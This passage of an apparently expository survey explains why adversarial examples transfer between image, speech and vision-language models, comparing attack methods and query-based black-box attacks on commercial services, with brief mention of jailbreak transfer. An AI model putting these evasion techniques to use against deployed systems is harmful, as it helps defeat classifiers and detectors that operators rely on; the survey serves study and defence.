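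In the main experiment, the researchers gave each training image a wrong label t. They either picked t at random for each image or used the same t for every image in a class, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". They made a small change to each image so that an ordinary network classified it as t, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of unaltered images that the new network labelled correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

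| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A network whose training images labelled "cat" all visibly showed dogs still learned to recognise many real cats. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the faint changes made to the training images must have carried information about cats.

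Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, which found that some information from robust features leaks into the random-label training set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. When a whole class shares the same wrong label, the visible features point to the wrong answer and should lower the score, so the 43.7 per cent result is the stronger evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those images. This is consistent with the idea that transfer depends on models learning the same fragile patterns, although five designs make a small sample.

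Fragile patterns may explain the adversarial examples that transfer, but they do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fail to transfer, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify well. Those examples apparently exploit quirks of a single model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how far these patterns belong to the data. They extracted non-robust features from a network trained on labelled images, then trained models on them using three methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Each method's score was its accuracy divided by its accuracy with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across all the methods, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for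 robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained by different methods. The way a model learns evidently affects which patterns it picks up, so similar training data alone does not ensure transfer.

Adversarial training poses another difficulty. It discourages a model from relying on fragile patterns, yet *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on ordinary models. The suggested reason is that ordinary models respond to small local details that differ between models, while adversarially trained ones respond to larger, more meaningful parts of the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports strong transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, which were sensitive in the same parts of the image, but only weak transfer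 outside that group. The two papers differ on how well adversarially trained surrogates work against ordinary targets, but both suggest that models can share weaknesses other than the fragile patterns of ordinary training.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out which measurable properties of two models decide whether an attack carries over, whatever gave the models those properties. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and ĝ for the surrogate's. If ε limits the straight-line length of the change, the best change for the surrogate is

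r = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖,

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient. Over a short distance, the target's loss rises by the dot product of r and g, which equals

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the attacker has the target itself, θ is zero and the rise is ε × ‖g‖, the most that any change of this length can achieve under the approximation. In the 10,000-input example, cos θ is exactly 2p − 1, so agreement on 75 per cent of the signs corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

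The size of the gradient, ‖g‖, depends only on the target and measures how sensitive it is to small changes in the input, while the alignment, cos θ, depends on both models. Neither term accounts for the risk that an attacker who takes many steps on a surrogate whose loss is uneven will end on a peak that other models lack. Demontis and colleagues therefore added a measure of variability, retraining the surrogate on different samples of the data and calculating how much its loss at the same point varied between copies. When variability is high, a peak on one copy may be missing from another, and probably from the target. This may be why the ten-step attack on ResNet-50 fooled that network almost every time but transferred less well than the one-step attack.

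The study's main image experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s. The researchers trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. For each type of model, they trained a complex version and a simpler one, usually penalising large weights to make the simpler version. The simpler targets had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. The simpler surrogates had less variable losses and produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. When the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's, the error rate from transferred examples tended to be closer to that of a direct attack. The main findings held for detectors of Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

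Gradient size and variability allow comparisons only between models of the same type. In the digit tests, for example, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Calculating the alignment requires the target's gradients, so an attacker with only black-box access cannot use it to choose a surrogate.

The formula doesn't work on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradients, but attacks computed on other models still fooled them on the digit task. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware task, where attacks changed only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool.

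Experiments that deliberately change gradient alignment give stronger evidence that it affects transfer than correlation alone. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes training eight pairs of small digit-recognition networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92 per cent for the parallel pairs and 17 per cent for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also reports that reducing alignment reduced transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

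The ImageNet networks of Liu and colleagues shared many adversarial examples even though their gradients were nearly perpendicular. Gradient alignment at the original image only partly explains transfer, because an attack of realistic size moves away from that image and the gradients change along the way. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) accounts for this with a lower bound on transfer that rises with both the similarity of the gradients and the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the input changes.

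The attack method affects which similarities between models matter for transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on deepfake detectors. Transfer depended more on whether the detectors had the same underlying network design for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. A low success rate may mean only that the attacker chose a poorly matched surrogate, and inputs made on a different surrogate may still fool the target easily.

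### Overlapping features inside the network

A newer explanation is based on a network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that networks often represent more features than these lists have dimensions. The features then have to overlap, which is called superposition, so raising one also changes others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small changes whose side effects all push the network towards a wrong answer.

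Stevinson and colleagues tested whether similar overlaps lead to transfer, using small networks with too few dimensions to keep all the classes apart. When inputs in the training data varied independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs became active in linked pairs, the rate rose to 33 per cent. When one overall pattern governed which inputs tended to occur together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. The researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts on networks with enough dimensions to keep all the classes apart.

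This may explain the aligned gradients that Demontis and colleagues measured, since correlations in the data push separate networks towards the same internal arrangement. However, the transfer rates come only from the artificial networks. In image classifiers, the researchers showed that attacks followed the predicted overlaps and that these overlaps were similar across training runs. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but not that it is the cause in every vulnerable model.

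### Shared inputs and private representations

Two networks can also give identical answers while representing their inputs quite differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use this fact to distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which directly alter a model's internal representation. They claim that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

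They first prove the claim for an idealised case. One network computes a representation φ(x) and then a score w · φ(x). A second network applies the same rotation to both the representation and w, so it gives the same score for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both scores. If the attacker instead adds the most effective change to the first network's representation, and then adds the same vector to the second's, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy.

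For a random rotation, the share of the effect that carries over averages zero. Half the time it is negative, which means the change helps the model. Its typical size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions it is about 1.2 per cent, and the chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

The researchers then trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting point. Using images from one class, they computed universal perturbations to make a network give a chosen wrong label. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to compute them. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on those networks, although they succeeded on the ones used to compute them. Perturbations of the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because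 the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

In tests of jailbreaks on language models and on 16 vision-language models, which accept both images and text, text attacks could transfer between models, though very unevenly. Attacks on internal representations generally failed to transfer unless the models represented their inputs similarly.

The 16 vision-language models received no images in that experiment, so it gives no direct evidence about altered images, and the paper's explanation of them is an interpretation. In these models, an adapter converts an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered image therefore acts on the language model much like a change to its internal representation. Among the models they could compare, no two represented the same images similarly just after the adapter, which would explain why earlier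 researchers had trouble transferring some image attacks.

Images complicate the distinction between data and representation, because an image is an input by any ordinary definition and altered images do transfer between image classifiers. If an image can count as either, the distinction predicts transfer only when someone has measured how similar the models' representations are. Gupta and colleagues describe their similarity measures as heuristic. They did not test models that process images and text together from the start, and they acknowledge that other researchers have transferred image attacks between vision-language models. Those attacks differed from theirs in several ways, such as aiming at one particular output instead of a general override of the model's instructions, and it is unclear which difference matters.

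Results from late 2026 show partial transfer between models that match pictures with text. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), adversarial examples computed on one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, fooled another version 83.52 per cent of the time when the task was to find the text for an image. They fooled ALBEF, which has a different design, 32.01 per cent of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) points to one likely obstacle to transfer. Different image encoders weight different regions of the same picture, and a language model attached to an encoder may rely on yet other regions when it writes its answer. A change that disturbs the surrogate can therefore fall on regions that matter little to the target.

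## Which choices make transfer more or less likely?

An attacker who works offline can choose the surrogate, the search method and the number of rounds, but can't change the target. Researchers often compare the effect of these choices to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares optimising a perturbation on the surrogate to training, and trying it on the target to testing. A perturbation that exploits quirks of the surrogate has overfitted and will fail on a target without them. Most methods for improving transfer adapt techniques that developers already use to stop models overfitting.

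### Momentum and flat peaks

The ordinary iterative attack ignores the gradients from earlier rounds. With momentum, the attacker keeps a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁.

The attacker then steps in the direction of the sign of gₖ₊₁. The factor μ sets how much of the old total remains, and dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries keeps any one round from dominating. If one pixel's entries in three rounds were +3, +3 and −1, with μ at 1, the totals would be 3, 6 and 5. The pixel value would rise in all three rounds, whereas the ordinary attack would lower it in the third. Such a brief reversal may come from a small bump in the surrogate's loss that other models lack.

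A related idea is to prefer flat peaks in the loss to sharp ones. Suppose the surrogate's loss has one peak of height 10 that drops by 4 with each step away from it, and another of height 8 that drops by only 0.5. A search on the surrogate alone would choose the sharp peak. If both peaks are shifted by two steps in the target, an example placed on the sharp one reaches a loss of 2 there, and an example on the flat one reaches 7. Attackers can look for flat peaks by averaging gradients over nearby points or by penalising steep surroundings. Zhang and colleagues warn that a region can look flat and still have sharp changes close by. They therefore combine two measures, the variation in the loss around the example and the largest gradient there, and report better transfer than with six earlier methods.

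Momentum doesn't eliminate overfitting. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) compared 23 attacks on ImageNet photographs. Transfer success for the three momentum methods levelled off within ten rounds, and running them for longer sometimes reduced it. The same happened in targeted attacks, where two of the methods never reached 3 per cent success and the third averaged 9.4 per cent.

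### Random changes to the input

Developers often train image classifiers on randomly shifted, resized or recoloured pictures, so that the models don't depend on details of particular photographs. An attacker can do something similar by applying a random change T to the image before computing each gradient:

g = ∇ₓL(f(T(x)), y).

Applying T and then running f also maps an image to scores, so each new T gives the attacker a slightly different surrogate without extra training. A perturbation that works across many of these surrogates is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. The earliest well-known method of this kind, diverse inputs (DI), randomly resizes the image and pads it back to full size.

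Zhao and colleagues found that the comparisons in which several later methods appeared to improve on DI had often been unequal. One of these methods, VT, uses random noise instead of resizing. When they computed examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on ResNet-50, VT succeeded 68.62 per cent of the time and DI 65.38 per cent, but VT averaged its gradient over 20 altered copies of the image in each round, while DI used one. With 20 copies each, DI reached 76.46 per cent. It also beat the three other methods in the comparison, which shifted the image, scaled its brightness, or mixed in pictures from other classes.

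Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI works best because it varies the input most. They measure variation by how far the random change moves the surrogate's top score. DI scored 0.23, and the next method scored 0.0017. The measure predicts the top and bottom of the ranking better than the middle. For example, VT varied the input less than brightness scaling did, yet it transferred better to all four undefended targets. Extra copies helped every method, and an attacker working offline usually has the additional computing time they require.

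### Several surrogates at once

In 2016 Liu and colleagues proposed computing each adversarial example against several networks at once. A large share of the targeted examples they made this way caused an unseen network to give the chosen label, which examples computed against a single network had almost never done.

The linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs show why this should help. Suppose that each classifier's weights match a common pattern of signs on 80 per cent of inputs and differ from it on the other 20 per cent, which are chosen at random for each classifier. Any two classifiers then agree on 68 per cent of the signs, because both match the pattern on 64 per cent and both differ from it on 4 per cent. A change of 0.01 per input, computed on one surrogate, lowers the target's total by 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, too little to overcome the margin of 0.5.

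With five surrogates, the attacker can follow the majority sign at each input. The majority matches the common pattern on about 94 per cent of inputs and agrees with the target on 76.5 per cent. The total then falls by 0.53, enough to flip the answer. With three surrogates it would fall by about 0.48, which is slightly too little. Adding surrogates can't raise the agreement above 80 per cent, because the target also departs from the pattern on some inputs. These figures hold only if the surrogates depart from the pattern independently. If all five departed on the same inputs, the majority would agree with the target no more often than a single surrogate does.

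In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ensembles in general. They split the shortfall in transfer into a part that depends on how vulnerable the surrogates are to the example, a part that depends on the ensemble's diversity, and a constant.

Many recent ensemble attacks also query the target. They craft an example on a weighted mixture of surrogates, try it on the target, adjust the weights based on its response, and repeat. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests favoured these attacks because the surrogates resembled the target, the targets had no defences, and few studies checked whether the queries contributed anything.

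Brau and colleagues compared eight published methods, which used between 3 and 20 surrogates, with simple baselines, including an average of the surrogates. Their benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some, the surrogates come from the same design family as the target, while in others they come from different families or the target has been made robust. The published methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario, and robust targets remained difficult for all of them.

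Success depended mainly on which surrogates the attacker had. Brau and colleagues found high transfer within a family of designs and sharply lower transfer across families. Adjusting the ensemble's weights by querying the target never improved on the plain average, and did worse than using queries only to check whether an example had worked. An attacker who prepares everything offline therefore seems to lose little by not refining the ensemble against the target.

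Transfer may not require a large collection of models either. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li et al. (2025) perturb the parameters and internal representations of a single surrogate while crafting the example, so the example has to work on many slightly different versions of the same network. They report a success rate 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, in a comparison that included ensembles.

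### Objectives set on internal features

The usual attack raises the loss at the network's output, but the output layer may be the part that differs most between models. Earlier layers detect colours, textures and parts of objects that many networks need. An attacker can therefore try to disrupt one of these layers instead, by maximising the distance

d(fₗ(x′), fₗ(x)),

where fₗ gives the network's internal values at layer l, x is the original image and x′ the altered one. If the features change enough, the final answer should change as well, on the surrogate and perhaps on other models.

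Zhao and colleagues tried attacks at different depths of the network. A middle layer always gave the best transfer, and the last layer did much worse than the early ones. They suggest that early layers capture little beyond colour and texture, while the last layer is too specific to the model.

One method that relied only on making the features different, without using the output loss, transferred less well to two of the ordinary targets than the basic iterative attack. The better methods concentrate on features that affect the surrogate's answer. Feature importance-aware attack (FIA), for example, hides random parts of the image, records which features continue to affect the answer, and gives those features more weight. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, FIA examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.6 per cent for the basic attack. They fooled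 ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for the basic attack.

### Comparing the methods

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers many more methods, most of them recent. The table gives some of the targets' error rates, in per cent, for examples computed on ResNet-50, again with a budget of 16 steps and ten rounds. Every method except the first row and the flat-peak search uses momentum, either alone or with another technique.

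| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack alone | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Search for flat peaks (MEF) | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| Random resizing and padding (DI) | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Several resized copies (DEM) | 93.1 | 91.0 | 48.2 |
| Mixing in other pictures (Admix) | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 |
| Random image operations and noise (OPS) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |
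| Weighted internal features (FIA) | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| Features sorted by whether they look model-specific (BFA) | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 |

Depending on the method, an attack can rarely work on ViT or work nine times in ten. But newer methods aren't always better. Wang and colleagues found that several gradient methods published after VT did not improve on it, and they, like Zhao and colleagues, blame unfair comparisons.

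DI does worse than Admix in the table but did much better in the earlier comparison. The number of copies probably explains the difference, since DEM, which extends DI to several resized copies, beats Admix on all three targets. OPS, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, does better still. Their finding that DI outperformed its successors therefore holds for the four they tested, all published by 2021, but not for the field today.

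The results for FIA are harder to reconcile. It transferred very well in Wang and colleagues' earlier study, but in Zhao and colleagues' later one it did slightly worse on ViT than momentum alone. Zhao and colleagues ran feature attacks for 50 rounds because these methods had not levelled off after ten, the number Wang and colleagues used throughout. That may account for part of the gap, but even the basic iterative attack crafted on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 more than twice as often in the earlier study as in the later one. The two studies used different images and possibly different versions of the networks. A success rate from one experimental setup is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in another, even when the surrogate's design and the budget are the same.

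Attacks that transfer better also tend to alter images more visibly. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same limit on how much it could change each pixel, then scored the altered images on five measures of visual similarity. Nearly all the transfer attacks altered images more visibly than the basic iterative attack did. One of them, CDA, trains a generator network to produce perturbations for any image in one pass. Its images fooled Inception-v3 97.8 per cent of the time and ViT 82.1 per cent, but by most of the measures they were also the most visibly altered. In a separate test, ten graduate students compared pairs of altered images and rated those from generators lowest in quality.

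Some methods leave traces that a defender might recognise. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60.43 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent for guessing. It identified the generators' images perfectly. The CDA images would stand out in bulk even without such a classifier, because the target labelled almost all of them "harp".

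### Matching the target's data

Both comparisons used public models trained on ImageNet, so surrogate and target had mostly learned from the same photographs. An attacker of a private system seldom has that advantage. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, faced this problem when they tried to test commercial services without knowing what data the companies had used. They then measured how much a mismatch in training data reduces an attack's success.

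They set three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they built one dataset from Bing's image search and one from Google's, and cleaned each by hand to leave 10,000 pictures. They trained three network designs with four different balances between the two classes. In about 13,000 tests, they varied the data source, network design and class balance separately or together.

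A mismatch in any of the three noticeably reduced the attacks' success. Class balance is easy to overlook because image benchmarks usually have balanced classes, while a service that detects fraud or abuse may see thousands of ordinary cases for each bad one. Alecci and colleagues found that a difference in balance alone could greatly weaken an attack, and that images from the rarer class were easier targets. They also found that simple ways of obscuring an image, which need no surrogate, were often effective. All the tasks had two classes, so these effects may be larger or smaller for a service with thousands of labels.

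### Should the surrogate itself be robust?

Attackers can download adversarially trained models as easily as ordinary ones, and either kind could make the better surrogate. An adversarially trained model relies less on fragile patterns and its loss changes more smoothly, so an attack on it has fewer quirks to overfit. But if an ordinary target depends on those fragile patterns, attacks made on a surrogate that doesn't use them may miss the target's main weakness.

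*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that surrogates trained to resist only small perturbations produced targeted examples that transferred better to ordinary networks, including transformers, than examples from ordinary or highly robust surrogates. More robust surrogates helped against targets that were also adversarially trained. The advantage of slightly robust surrogates is consistent with the lower bound in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, since a little robustness could make the surrogate smoother without making its gradients too different from the target's.

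The largest recent test is *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained a version of each of 36 network designs and compared it with the ordinary version. Their transfer tests used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, with 2,000 photographs and a budget of 16 steps. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

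| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones, by about 6 percentage points against ordinary targets and 35 against adversarially trained targets. The adversarially trained models in the study were less accurate to begin with, labelling only 50 to 72 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but the choice of surrogate still made a large difference against the same targets. Some closely related pairs, such as two sizes of DenseNet, were exceptions in which ordinary surrogates also transferred well.

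The robust models in this study were only mildly robust, having been trained against changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, an eighth of what the attacker could use. The result supports using slightly robust surrogates, as in the 2021 work, but does not show whether strongly robust ones would do as well against ordinary targets.

Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that whether an adversarially trained surrogate improves transfer depends on the target's design. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, it did slightly worse against DenseNet-121 (77.7 versus 79.6 per cent) and also worse against VGG-19, but far better against Inception-v3 (81.1 versus 43.6 per cent) and ViT (73.3 versus 21.2 per cent). Against an adversarially trained target, the ordinary surrogate produced an error rate of 22.1 per cent, no higher than the target's error rate on unaltered images. The adversarially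 trained surrogate raised it to 62.0 per cent, with a perturbation budget twice the one used in the target's training.

*RobustBlack* (2024) also reports that whether the surrogate and target are similarly robust can strongly affect success, but other researchers have found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. Averaging over different kinds of target could hide the effect of robustness if it helps against some and hurts against others. A mildly robust surrogate seems reasonable when the attacker knows nothing about the target, but the evidence doesn't show that more robustness is always better.

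A surrogate's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested IAA, a version of ResNet-50 with internal connections and activation functions tuned for transfer. It labelled only 34.9 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, yet its adversarial examples fooled DenseNet-121 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for the unmodified ResNet-50. Its outputs were also less similar to the target's than those of the unmodified network. This may not conflict with the importance of similar surrogates in TransferBench, because models from the same design family do not necessarily produce similar outputs on ordinary images. The comparison also covered only six surrogates and one target.

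Stopping the surrogate's training early can also help transfer. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon attribute this benefit to flatness of the loss surface. They challenge the common explanation that an unfinished model is more robust because networks pick up fragile patterns late in training.

### Speech recognition

Transfer has been much weaker between systems that turn speech into text. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, notes that most attack papers hadn't tested transfer, and that attempts in the rest had largely failed. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a finding that targeted examples made by optimisation failed to transfer even between two copies of DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed used in training. The paper also cites an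 analysis of a simpler speech-command model that identified as obstacles both large vocabularies and recurrent networks, which process sound in sequence and carry information forward from one moment to the next.

Part of the contrast with images comes from the attacker's goal. Most image studies count any wrong label as success, while an attacker of a speech system usually wants it to transcribe a particular sentence. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) calls such attacks "very targeted". A vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows 170,000⁵, or about 10²⁶, five-word outputs, compared with ten labels in CIFAR-10. The paper hypothesizes that transfer becomes harder as the goal becomes more precise, which would make the gap between speech and images smaller than it looks. The low targeted success of momentum methods on photographs is consistent with this. However, a precise goal can't be the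 only factor, because the paper also reports targeted examples that transfer between speech models with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled recordings.

The attack method may also matter. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failed examples had overfitted to DeepSpeech, not that the models are too different, and that a sturdier perturbation could transfer. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. Its creators simulated random noise while crafting the audio, which then transferred from an open-source recogniser to one made by the Chinese company iFlytek. In the paper's own tests, 5 of 10 commands transferred to other models at a moderate level of added noise. Ten commands are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result shows that transfer between speech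 systems is possible.

More recent audio attacks optimise the perturbation against a model's internal features, as image attacks had already done. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) guides the perturbation with low-level acoustic features, which should differ less between recognisers than features from the later stages that turn sound into words. The method improved the transfer of earlier attacks on three modern speech-recognition models without reducing audio quality.

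## What does access to the target's answers add?

An attacker who prepares everything offline has to guess how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Querying the target reduces this guesswork, but the target's owner can record every query. The attacker can use the answers to train a better surrogate, search for an adversarial example on the target itself, or check whether a finished input works.

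### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can send inputs to a classifier and see only the label that comes back. The attacker starts with a few inputs of the right kind (a hundred handwritten digits in the experiments), collects the target's label for each, and trains a surrogate on them. A surrogate trained on so little data is a poor imitation, but it is good enough to suggest what to ask next. For each input x, the attacker creates a new one,

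x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ f_y(x)),

where y is the target's label for x, f_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size. This moves x in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's label for the new input helps to show where the boundary should run. The attacker queries the new inputs, retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set, and repeats.

Each round doubles the set, so a hundred digits become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues extended only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third, which reduced the total after six rounds to 2,000 queries. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. When one neural network imitated another, this raised the two networks' agreement on test digits from 78 to 89 per cent, or to 83 per cent when combined with random selection. Decision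 trees were much harder to imitate, and agreement was only 49 per cent with both refinements.

They then tried the method on commercial services from Amazon and Google that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. They uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to both, obtained two models with about 92 per cent accuracy, and attacked them through the public interfaces. They computed 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate with the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the percentage that the hosted models misclassified.

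| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 (with both refinements) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

These targets were easy to attack because the budget was 0.3 of the full brightness range, nearly five times the 16 steps common in tests on photographs, and the researchers had supplied the training data. The results show that the attack works through a commercial interface, but they are weak evidence about the models that Amazon or Google train for their own products.

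The queries may not have raised the success rate much either. Amazon documented that its service used logistic regression. In a separate experiment with the same budget, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94 per cent of the time, even though each model was trained on a different set of 10,000 digits. An attacker who had that much labelled data and guessed the model type could probably have done about as well against Amazon without sending a query. The queries removed the need to collect the data and guess the model type.

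Retraining did not protect the Google model. The researchers added the adversarial examples to its training data and attacked again with a new surrogate. The new attack fooled the model 94.2 per cent of the time after three rounds and 100 per cent after six.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier researchers had much less success with the method on larger networks and in targeted attacks. The method also produces queries that resemble one another, since each new input is a slightly altered old one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) cites SEAT, a detector that exploits this similarity and can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model.

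### Searching on the target itself

An attacker can also do without a surrogate and search on the target directly. If the target returns scores, the attacker can compute a loss from them and measure its slope by comparing two nearby inputs:

(L(x + σu, y) − L(x, y)) / σ ≈ u · ∇ₓL(x, y).

Here u is a direction of length one and σ is a small step. This finite-difference method needs no access to the model's parameters. An attacker who changes one input value at a time could use 10,001 queries to recover every weight of the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, but a photograph has too many values for this to be practical.

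Using random directions takes fewer queries, because an attack can succeed with a rough gradient. An estimate built from q random directions in a space of d dimensions has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the true gradient. In the linear example, 2,500 directions give a cosine of about 0.5. If the change can have the same straight-line length as changing every input by 0.01, a step of that length along the estimate is just enough to use up the margin of 0.5. On a real network, attackers usually take many steps and estimate a rough gradient at each one. Other attacks, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, skip the gradient and keep whichever random changes help.

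If the target returns only a label, small changes to an image usually have no effect the attacker can see. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the target already labels differently, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original until the label changes back. By halving the remaining interval with each query, the attacker can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in about ten queries. The attacker then tries slightly different directions from the original image to find one where the boundary is closer. Testing whether a new direction is better takes one query at the current distance.

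The number of queries varies widely. The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). The table combines that paper's median counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with those of Li and colleagues for targeted attacks.

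| Attack | Answers it uses | Queries for a chosen wrong label | Queries for any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 3,066 | not tested |
| NES | Scores | 10,213 | not tested |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 12,625 | 1,752 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 69,509 | 4,555 |
| RayS | Labels | not tested | 328 |

The two studies used different networks and different limits on how much an image could be changed, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Even the attack that needs the fewest queries in the table takes hundreds per image, whereas an attacker who trains a surrogate can reuse it for any number of images.

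### Checking and refining a transferred input

Checking whether a finished input works on the target takes the fewest queries. Sending several candidates, each computed on a different surrogate, improves the odds that at least one works. If each has a 30 per cent chance and the chances are independent, at least one of five will work 83 per cent of the time. Candidates made from the same image tend to fail together, so the real gain is probably smaller.

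A transferred input that fails may still be close to one that works. Hybrid attacks use it as the starting point for a search on the target, and can also use the surrogate's gradient to guide the search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this guidance helps when the target returns only labels. The search estimates the gradient of the distance to the decision boundary with respect to direction. With q random directions and one query for each, the estimate has an average cosine of about √(2q/πd) with the true gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 200 directions, the cosine is only 0.03.

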